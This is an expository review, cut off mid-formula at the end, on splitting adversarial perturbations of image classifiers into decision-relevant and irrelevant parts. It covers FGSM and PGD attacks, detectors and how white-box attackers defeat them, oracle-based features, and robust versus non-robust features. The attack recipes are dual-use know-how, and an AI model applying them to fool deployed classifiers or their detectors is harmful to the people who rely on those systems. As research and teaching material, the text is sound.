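# Splitting adversarial perturbations into parts that matter to the decision and parts that do not

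## What it means to split an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. In the usual example, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. Most defences either train the network to resist such changes or try to detect them in incoming inputs. A smaller body of work splits the perturbation into parts, on the idea that some of the change acts on features the decision depends on while the rest has little or no effect. Separating these parts might explain why an attack works and help to stop it.

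A classifier is a function that maps an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, to one label from a fixed set. A feature is any quantity computable from x that a decision can depend on, such as the brightness of one pixel, the presence of whiskers, or the output of a single unit inside a network. An input is benign if nobody has tampered with it. If x is benign and x′ is an adversarial input made from it, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. The correct decision is the label that an ideal judge, called the oracle, gives to the input. In practice the oracle is nearly always a human.

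### Small changes and how attackers find them

Two measures of size are common. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. An attacker with a budget ε may use any δ whose norm is at most ε, which keeps x′ inside a ball around x. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture what looks alike to a person, and they admit that the ℓ∞ ball is only a first approximation. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, point out that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows ℓ2 lengths of up to 28ε. Robustness figures under the two norms are therefore not comparable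 at equal ε.

Attackers who can see inside the network mostly search with gradients. The loss L is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇L, holds for every pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

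x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, this one step took a simple linear classifier of MNIST digits to an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one, and whenever a step leaves the ball it pulls the result back to the nearest allowed point. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

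### The split, worked on a linear classifier

We can split an adversarial perturbation δ into two components, δ = δ_rel + δ_irr. The relevant component δ_rel changes features that a decision depends on, and the irrelevant component δ_irr is the rest.

An adversarial perturbation δ may have no irrelevant part, since the attacker chose it to do damage. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) show in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, how closely attack and relevance are tied. Near a benign input x, the network's confidence in a class at x + δ is roughly its confidence at x plus g·δ, where g is the gradient of that confidence at x. For the class the network currently predicts, the entries of g with large magnitude mark the pixels that matter most, and −g is the direction that lowers confidence fastest. Under this approximation, a perturbation exactly along −g would have no irrelevant part.

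Real attacks deviate from that direction, partly because of the sign operation. *SEGA* (2025) describes an attack on models that rate image quality and gives the example of a pixel whose gradient is 0.0001. Changing that pixel hardly affects the score, but the sign of 0.0001 is 1, so the pixel receives the full ε. The attack filters out such entries to make the perturbation harder to see.

A classifier with two inputs can show the arithmetic. Its score is w·x − 1, with w = (0.6, 0.8), and it answers "yes" when the score is positive. The benign input x = (1, 1) scores 0.4. An attacker adds δ = (−0.9, 0.1), which lowers the score to −0.06 and flips the answer to "no".

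Only movement along w can change this score. Since w has length 1, the part of δ along w is (w·δ)w = −0.46 × (0.6, 0.8):

| | Vector | Length | Share of squared length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | (−0.9, 0.1) | 0.906 | 100% | −0.46 |
| δ_rel | (−0.276, −0.368) | 0.46 | 26% | −0.46 |
| δ_irr | (−0.624, 0.468) | 0.78 | 74% | 0 |

About a quarter of the perturbation, by squared length, causes the whole change. The rest has no effect, so the biggest visible change is not the cause of the error. The sign of a change can also be misleading, since δ raises the second coordinate by 0.1 while the relevant component lowers it.

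A better attack would put more of its perturbation along w. The sign method would use (−ε, −ε), which has 98% of its squared length along w. This share drops when there are many weights of unequal size, because the sign method changes every input by the same amount, however small its weight. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the share is about 64%. For random noise, the share is on average only one part in n, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the noise's expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero. This fits one of their experiments, in which a network trained on images with random noise still erred on 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign inputs, about as often as a network without such training (89.4%). Training on the adversarial inputs themselves brought the rate down to 17.9%.

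The linear picture carries over only partly to deep networks. The networks studied here are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a benign input and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie on different linear pieces, with more pieces to cross in the attack direction than in a random one. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the benign input and still fool the network. They also restarted PGD many times from random points around the same image, and the resulting perturbations did similar damage but were at nearly 90° to one another. They took this as a sign that no single small subspace captures all attacks. The angles alone don't prove that, because two perturbations that share a relevant component holding 5% of their squared length, and have unrelated remainders, are also at about 87° to each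 other.

### Three choices behind every split

The linear example quietly settled some matters on which the published methods differ.

Which parts of a perturbation are relevant depends on whose decision counts. The vector w belongs to the model, so "relevant" meant relevant to the model's answer. The oracle may rely on quite different features, so a change can matter to the model but not to the oracle, or the reverse.

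Splits also differ in their benign reference. Subtracting the clean original x from x′ gives the perturbation, while a collection of benign training data can define which features or directions are relevant. The linear example used x for the subtraction and took its direction from w alone, without using training data at that stage. Other methods learn their directions from data and then apply them to an input without access to its clean original. A method that works only from the network's weights and the input at hand uses neither reference.

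The last choice is the space in which to split. In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues split in pixel space. They write an image as the sum of two images, so each component of δ can be viewed as a picture. The alternative is to split the change in the network's internal activations. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) gives an example from a network that averages feature vectors over many image patches before it classifies the image. Under a PGD attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, individual patches flipped to that label until they dominated the average. This is an illustration, not a systematic test, but unlike a map of pixel changes, it shows which patches the attack flipped.

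### The component test

A direct way to check a proposed split is to add each component alone to the benign input and see which one changes the model's answer. In the linear example, x + δ_rel = (0.724, 0.632) scores −0.06, which changes the answer, while x + δ_irr = (0.376, 1.468) scores 0.4, the same as the benign input.

The result is this clear only because the model is linear and the split follows w. Suppose someone split the perturbation (−0.3, −0.3) by coordinate instead. One half alone lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.22, and the other alone lowers it to 0.16, so neither flips the answer. Both together lower it to −0.02, which does flip the answer, but the test does not show which half is responsible.

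With real networks, each part may flip the decision on its own. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2018) separated the part of a perturbation shared with attacks on retrained copies of a network from the part peculiar to the network under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the whole perturbation changed the original network's answer on 68.3% of images, the shared part on 63.7% and the peculiar part on 60.2%. However, the shared part in this test was a fresh attack on the other copies at full strength. The component of the original perturbation in that direction is much weaker, with about 8% of the squared length according to the coefficients that He and colleagues report. The peculiar part was what remained of the original perturbation after subtraction, and it fooled the network nearly as often as the whole. One therefore has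 to show that δ_irr does not flip the answer, in addition to showing that δ_rel does.

Johnson and Rim ran that second half of the test on MNIST. They used a network's weights and activations to compute seven directions, out of 784, to which its output should be most sensitive. A strong battery of attacks fooled the network on 28.01% of test images. When they deleted the part of each perturbation that lay in those seven directions, the rate fell to 9.20%. When they deleted the part that lay in seven random directions instead, it fell to 25.42%.

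The gap is large, but some of it may come from a difference in length. Seven random directions hold on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, and the seven sensitive directions presumably hold far more, so deleting the sensitive ones leaves a shorter perturbation. Length matters a lot here, since reducing the same attacks' budget by a quarter, with no deletion, cut their success from 28.01% to 11.08%. Removing equal length in other directions would show how much of the effect comes from the sensitive directions themselves. About a third of the successful attacks survived deletion of the sensitive directions, so those seven do not contain everything relevant.

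### Detecting attacks without the original

All these tests require the original input x, but a deployed detector has only the perturbed input x′. In the linear example, it receives (0.1, 1.1), whose dot product with w is 0.94, the sum of 1.4 from the benign input and −0.46 from the attack. The detector cannot recover the two terms from this sum, and a benign input at (0.1, 1.1) would look the same. The component test can therefore validate a split in experiments where x is known, but a detector needs a substitute for x, such as statistics of benign data or an estimate of the clean input. Purification, which processes an input before classification to remove any perturbation, needs a substitute too. It also cannot erase everything along w, because the classifier's legitimate evidence lies in that direction.

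Detectors usually give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm above some threshold. One measure that recurs in the experiments is the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector recognises 95% of the positives, then report the share of negatives it classifies correctly. If adversarial inputs are the positives, a value of 90% means that the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of benign inputs. Some authors count benign inputs as the positives, in which case 90% means that the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign inputs.

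The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The AUC can make a detector look better than it is. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, an older method that flags inputs far from the training data had an AUC of 70.25% against the fast gradient sign method, but a true negative rate of only 8.76%. Neither measure accounts for how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is adversarial and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of benign inputs, only about 2% of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

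### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a detector for the linear classifier could measure movement perpendicular to w and flagged inputs with a lot of it. It would catch δ = (−0.9, 0.1). An attacker who knew about the detector would send δ_rel alone, which flips the answer just as well and has no perpendicular movement to flag. A detector that relies on the irrelevant component is especially vulnerable because an attacker can drop or reshape that component most easily.

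Yang and colleagues distinguish between grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the added defence, and white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows and optimises against both. Liu and colleagues use "white-box" for full knowledge of the target model, which leaves it unclear whether a separate detector belongs to the target.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the difference for a small detector network that reads a CIFAR-10 classifier's internal activations. They tested it on an even mix of benign and adversarial inputs, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the grey-box setting, the detector's accuracy was above 90% against attacks that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They then had the attacker increase a weighted sum of two losses, (1 − σ) times the classifier's plus σ times the detector's.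 At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier still got fewer than 30% of the images right. They trained a new detector against such attackers, and its accuracy was above 70% for every σ they tried, though that test used the same type of attack as the training.

Purification can fail completely under white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues compared their own method with HGD and APE-GAN, two learned filters that clean an image before the classifier sees it. Under grey-box PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, the classifier's accuracy was 75.93% with HGD and 59.28% with APE-GAN. Under white-box ℓ∞ attacks, it was 0.0% with either filter, the same as with no defence.

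## Comparing the model's features with those of an ideal judge

The linear example gave the model a direction w but no oracle. Suppose the oracle uses only the first of the two numbers and answers "yes" when it is positive. The model answers "yes" when 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1 is positive, so both answer "yes" to the benign input (1, 1). Lowering the second number by 0.6 takes the model's score from 0.4 to −0.08 and flips its answer, but the correct answer stays "yes" because the first number hasn't changed. Adding (−1.2, 0.9) to the benign input instead leaves the model's score at 0.4, but the first number falls to −0.2 and the correct answer becomes "no".

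Splitting a perturbation by the oracle's decision is easy here because the oracle is a formula. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a theoretical study, also defines its oracle by a formula. The true label is proportional to the input's coordinate along one direction, so the perturbations that preserve the label are exactly those orthogonal to that direction. The component of δ that matters to the oracle is then its projection onto that direction. Human judges provide no such direction, and the work in this section aims to reach useful results without one.

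### Two feature spaces

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) describes the classifier f₁ and the oracle f₂ as each having two steps. A function g turns the input into features, and a simple rule c, such as a linear one, turns the features into a label. In a deep network, g₁ covers every layer before the final classification layer.

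Each side also has its own distance, d₁ or d₂, which measures how far apart two inputs are in its feature space. Two different images can be at distance zero. For example, if a background pixel plays no part in how a person recognises a handwritten 0, changing it does not move the image in the person's feature space.

An input x′ is then adversarial with respect to a benign input x if the classifier labels the two differently, the oracle labels them the same, and the distance d₂ between them is below a small threshold r₂. A classifier is "strong-robust" if, for almost all pairs that the oracle labels the same and whose distance d₂ is below r₂, it gives both inputs the same label with probability above 1 − η, where η is small.

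The main theorem assumes that f₁ is continuous almost everywhere. In the form the proof uses, this means that two inputs closer than some r₁ in the classifier's feature space get the same label with probability 1. The theorem states that f₁ is strong-robust if and only if closeness for the oracle implies closeness for the classifier:

d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < r₂ ⇒ d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)) < r₁

(The paper calls this a "finer topology" for the classifier. By the usual definition, the implication makes it the coarser one.)

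The "if" half is straightforward. Any x′ that is close to x for the oracle is also close for the classifier, so by continuity it gets the same label. For the "only if" half, Wang and colleagues suppose that some pair of inputs is close for the oracle but far apart for the classifier, and they conclude that the classifier labels the two differently. That doesn't follow, because continuity doesn't guarantee that distant inputs get different labels. A classifier that always outputs 1, which they mention as a trivially strong-robust case, could extract any number of extra features without ever changing its output. The "only if" half therefore needs the further assumption that changing the extra features can move an input across the decision boundary.

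The continuity assumption is also stronger than it looks. A network's label stays constant in some neighbourhood of most inputs, but using a single r₁ for all inputs requires a gap in the data around the boundary. Wang and colleagues treat inputs near the boundary separately and argue that they are rare for a well-trained classifier.

With those caveats, the theorem gives four cases:

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
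|---|---|---|
| Some of the oracle's, plus others | No | No |
| All of the oracle's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | Yes | No |

On this account, one unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier in the second row vulnerable, even if it scores perfectly on benign data. For example, Wang and colleagues cite an attack that evaded two learned detectors of malicious PDF files every time. The detectors used superficial features, such as the presence of a long comment section, which doesn't affect what the file does when opened.

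Whether "one feature is enough" depends on how far an attacker can move that feature. For example, suppose a model's score is x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the oracle uses only x₁. For an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, the attacker must lower x₂ by more than 50 to make the score negative. The framework allows this because the oracle's distance does not depend on x₂. But if x₂ is a pixel limited to values between 0 and 1, the attacker can change the score by at most 0.01, so only inputs already near the boundary are at risk.

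Wang and colleagues also derived a training method that penalises the difference between the features g₁ of an image and those of a randomly perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 images altered by the fast-gradient-sign method by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, it raised a network's accuracy from 20.92% to 65.98%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 94%. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under attack from 91.53% to 92.76%, while training on adversarial inputs raised it to 95.57%. These tests used only the one-step fast-gradient-sign attack, so they provide little evidence about stronger attacks.

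The closest their paper comes to an actual split is a proposal to compare g₁(x) with g₁(x′) and remove the feature dimensions that change most, on the hypothesis that attackers exploit those. This identifies what matters to the attack, but the oracle could also need a dimension that changes a lot.

### Reacting too much and reacting too little

Wang and colleagues define adversarial inputs by the first kind of error in the two-number example, where the model's answer changes and the correct one does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this error together with its opposite. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an input within distance ε of x that changes the model's label, assuming the oracle's label stays the same. An invariance-based adversarial example, also within ε, changes the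 oracle's label to another valid class but not the model's label. Without the distance bound, the invariance-based definition would count any ordinary picture of an 8 that the model mistakes for a 3 as an attack on every picture of a 3.

Protecting a model against one error can cause the other. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change to x that changes its correct label. In a space such as pixel space, some much larger changes leave the correct label the same, and a model trained to keep its answer constant only within ε\* may get these wrong. Training it over a larger radius covers more of them, but the larger ball also contains the input at distance ε\* whose correct label has changed, so the model is trained to give that input the old label too.

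Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, but random noise of the same length is invisible. A single ℓ2 radius therefore cannot separate the noise, which a model should ignore, from the pineapple, which should affect its decision.

Finding a distance that would solve the problem is no easier than the original classification task. Suppose every input were closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Then we could classify every new input correctly by storing one example per class and using the label of the nearest one. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us such a distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

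### Forty people as the oracle

To measure the second error, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes to an image that alter which digit it shows. Their method for changing few pixels starts from a test image, say an 8, and finds the closest training image from another class, say a 3, after applying small rotations, shifts and rescalings to the training images. The difference between the two images includes the pixels that turn the 8 into a 3, but also incidental ones, such as those from a slightly longer stroke. They group the changed pixels into clusters, apply every subset of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to pick a promising result. Dropping the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The method splits a perturbation into relevant and irrelevant components according to the oracle's decision, without using any classifier under attack.

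They made 100 such images. For each of two ℓ∞ budgets (0.3 and 0.4 on pixel values from 0 to 1), they made another 100 by moving each pixel as far towards a target digit as the budget allowed. One of them also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

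The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The automatic ℓ∞ attacks succeeded 21% of the time at budget 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the hand-made images succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. The labellers were unanimous on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so confusion among them can't explain these results.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the successful images and counted how often each agreed with the new human label. On images with a few changed pixels, an undefended network agreed 80% of the time, and every defended model agreed less often, the lowest at 27%. On images changed within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD at that budget never agreed. The samples are small (the 33% is seven of 21 images), but the undefended network agreed more often than the defended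 models in every comparison.

A model with a mathematical guarantee also did badly. It is proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images made with that limit, it matched the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time. It matched the human label on only 12% of the hand-made images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now read as different digits.

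The side effect also extends to larger perturbations than the protection does. Networks trained against PGD at budget 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under that attack but only 7% at budget 0.4. Yet a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on the invariance-based images at 0.3 and above.

Such models pass ordinary tests because a tidy dataset can contain features that are too robust. In a small model by Tramèr and colleagues, the oracle labels each input by a feature with value +0.5 or −0.5, so a change slightly above 0.5 alters the correct label. A second feature, with value +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but matches it in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores well and withstands every change up to 0.99, including those that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels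 may be such a feature for the digit 8 in MNIST. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

All these experiments use MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models that withstand large perturbations. For colour photographs, the importance of the effect depends on how often perturbations of the sizes allowed would change the label a person gives.

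### Sorting perturbations by the oracle's label

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) takes up that question on CIFAR-10. It calls a perturbed image within the permitted ball oracle-invariant if the oracle gives it the same label as the original image, and oracle-sensitive if the label changes. Unlike the two kinds of example in Tramèr and colleagues, these sets depend only on the image, the bound and the oracle, not on any model. The paper sorts whole perturbations but does not divide any of them into parts. A perturbation that turns a frog into a deer is oracle-sensitive even if most of it is unnecessary for that change, like the extra clusters on the digit 8.

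Addepalli and colleagues treat every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as invisible and therefore oracle-invariant. At 32/255, many attacks change what a person sees. At 16/255, both kinds occur, and low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than other images do. Ordinary adversarial training does poorly at 16/255. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the accuracy of PGD-trained networks on benign images from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute this drop to images that look partly like a deer but carry the training label "frog".

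### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Addepalli and colleagues use a toy distribution from earlier work to argue that the type of perturbation depends on the model under attack. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. There are also, say, 100 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1, so any one of them predicts y barely better than guessing.

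The average of the weak features has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean (for y = +1), so a classifier that uses this sign is right about 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.4 against the label, the mean becomes −0.2y and the accuracy falls to about 2.3%. The same shift applied to x₁ moves it from 1 to 0.6, or from −1 to −0.6, so its sign never changes and a classifier that uses only x₁ stays 90% accurate.

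The component test shows that the weak part of a 0.4 shift in all 101 features does all the damage to the averaging classifier. This part holds 99% of the shift's squared length. If the oracle reads the sign of x₁, neither the weak part nor the strong part changes its answer, so the whole perturbation is oracle-invariant, as Addepalli and colleagues expect of attacks on ordinary networks.

They also claim that attacks on a robust model produce oracle-sensitive perturbations. Their example is the classifier that uses only x₁, with a shift of the same size, twice the weak features' mean. With these numbers that shift is 0.4, which changes neither the classifier's answer nor the oracle's. The attacker would need a budget above 1 to change the classifier's answer, and the oracle's answer would then change too, so the classifier's new answer would be correct.

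The toy example also shows how much the split depends on outside knowledge. Nothing in the distribution marks x₁ as the oracle's feature, and it agrees with the label less often than the average of the weak features does. The best classifier for benign data combines all 101 features and is right about 98.8% of the time, but its accuracy is only about 6.7% when the attacker shifts the weak ones. A feature that Wang and colleagues call "unnecessary" is therefore one the oracle doesn't need, though it may still help predict the label. One could instead sort features by whether they still predict the label after the worst permitted shift, which is the idea behind robust and non-robust features. This needs no oracle beyond the labels in the data.

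### What stands in for the oracle

The most common substitute for the oracle is a limit on the perturbation's size. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that reads medical scans, writes the requirement as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h is the human observer, and notes that researchers often generate adversarial examples under a fixed bound instead. The bound is easy to check, but it leads to the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues measured, which is small when the bound is tiny and grows as the bound increases.

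Human labellers avoid that problem but are too slow to consult during training, which may need millions of perturbed images. In computer security, a program can sometimes replace them. In the attack on PDF detectors, a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) ran each altered file to check that it still behaved maliciously. Wang and colleagues point out that the sandbox is slow and takes a lot of computing power, which is why people use learned detectors.

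Addepalli and colleagues use neural networks as a substitute for the ideal judge. To generate oracle-invariant images, their attack maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty based on LPIPS, which measures the visual similarity of two images by comparing a network's internal activations. For oracle-sensitive images, they take the model's own prediction at a larger perturbation as a hint of what a person would see, and mix it into the training target with a weight of up to 20%. To evaluate at 16/255, they use two attacks that query the model without using its gradients, because the resulting images tend to keep their apparent class.

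This comparison is somewhat circular because the activations behind LPIPS come from a running average of the model being trained. Addepalli and colleagues chose a robust network because its LPIPS distances separated oracle-sensitive from oracle-invariant perturbations. For that check, however, they simply counted attacks on a robust model as sensitive and attacks on an ordinary model as invariant. They also prove that a large enough LPIPS penalty makes the attack oracle-invariant, but this result is nearly trivial because such a penalty leaves the image almost unchanged.

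The method improved results modestly. With a large network on CIFAR-10, it reached 58.04% accuracy against a strong set of white-box attacks at 8/255, compared with 56.17% for the best earlier method, and 35.31% against the query attacks at 16/255, compared with 30.87%. Benign accuracy was unchanged at about 85%. In a smaller network, removing both substitutes for the oracle lowered benign accuracy from 80.24% to 77.16% but raised accuracy against a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. It is unclear whether the substitutes actually lowered robustness by those two points, because the benchmark scores every attacked image by its original label, and some of those images may look like another class to a person.

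## Robust and non-robust features

Sorting features by whether they survive an attack takes a measure of how well each one predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use correlation. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature f so that its mean over benign data is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

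E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over benign inputs and their labels. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation stays at least γ when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A robust feature meets the second condition for some γ > 0. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0, so an attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero. In the toy distribution with one strong and a hundred weak features, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.89, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.8. A shift of 0.4 changes these values to −0.89 and 0.4. A feature that is robust at one budget can be non-robust at a larger one.

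Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. Non-robust features are therefore relevant to the model's decision. On benign data they also predict the correct label, even though the person who assigns that label doesn't see them. Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that real image datasets contain many such features.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

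The first experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. It used a network trained against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, written g(x), are the features from which it computes its answer. For each training image x, the experiment took another training image x₀ at random and changed it by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to bring its features as close as possible to g(x). The resulting image received x's label. Anything the robust network does not respond to should stay as it was in x₀, and because x₀ was chosen at random, it carries no information about the label.

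They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

| Training images | Training method | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
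| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, and the control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features are in the data. The new network is still far less robust than the network whose features it was supposed to inherit. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to differences between rebuilt and original images, since accuracy under the weaker attack was higher, at 62.49%, on rebuilt test images.

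### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment instead left only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with incorrect labels.

In the stricter version, each class has a fixed target, the next class in the list. A cat is perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer", while a deer is perturbed towards "dog" and labelled "dog". A new network trained on these images will get an ordinary deer wrong if it relies on what people see, because it has learned to label animals shaped like deer as "dog". If it relies on the perturbations instead, it can get an ordinary deer right, but only if the perturbation towards "deer" contains features that ordinary deer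 also have.

The new network labelled 43.7% of the original test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 16.2%, where guessing would give 10%. With wrong labels drawn at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

Random labels are a weaker test than fixed targets because a perturbation may move some robust features slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from those changes. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, training with random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy. With fixed targets, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test images, as expected if it had learned only from what people see in the images.

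So an ordinary attack changes something that distinguishes the classes in benign images, but the experiment doesn't isolate the part of δ that does this. The new network was trained on whole perturbations, and it might have learned the same thing even if only a small part of each one was predictive and the rest was useless.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the work, offers distillation as another explanation, in which the new network may simply copy the old one by learning from its answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. They claim that it copies the old network's features.

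They concede a gap in the definition that Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Suppose a feature a always equals the label, and b is a quantity unrelated to the label that an attacker can easily shift by 2. Then (a + b)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.71, and the attacker can drive it to −0.71 without changing a. The definition counts this as a useful non-robust feature, although b doesn't help predict the label. But a new network trained on perturbations of b would learn nothing about benign images, so features of this kind can't explain the 43.7%.

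### Attacks that use no feature of the data

An adversarial example could also exploit a quirk of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples on purpose. He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten more of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting points. For an image x with correct label y and target label t, his attack searches for a nearby x′ that makes this sum small:

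L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, t, and the second keeps the other ten networks at the correct one. The second term discourages perturbations that add real features of class t, because those would push all eleven networks towards t.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the network f on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). On a freshly trained network, PGD's examples produced the target label 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his examples. The new network classified 2.5% of the original test images correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

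Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. As long as some do, removing a network's quirks will not make it robust. They also welcomed the link between transfer and learning. In their own tests, the architectures that learned most from one network's relabelled images were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples.

They also argue that real features must dominate in ordinary attacks, because a network trained on the relabelled images follows the perturbations more than the visible content. This part of their reply holds less generally. Networks did follow the perturbations more in their own result (43.7% against 16.2%) and in Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD under an ℓ2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%), but in his ℓ∞ repetition the network followed the visible content more (40.4% against 23.7%).

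Nakkiran also gives a case in which the data have no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9, where black and white pixel values differ by 2. Training a deep network to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 such images forces it to memorise the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changes its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gives a robust network, so the vulnerability comes from memorising the wrong labels.

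He also considers the definition of non-robust features empty. For any robust feature, there is a function that takes the same values on all benign data but different values on nearby inputs, and this function counts as useful and non-robust. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense. The relabelling experiment adds evidence about the features that networks actually learn.

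### How many ordinary attacks use features?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call an adversarial example a bug if it works without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data. They measure this with four extra networks, trained like the one under attack but from different random starting points. Let F(x) be the average of the four networks' output probabilities. The measure is

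JS_Δ = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / average of JS(F(x₁), F(x₂))

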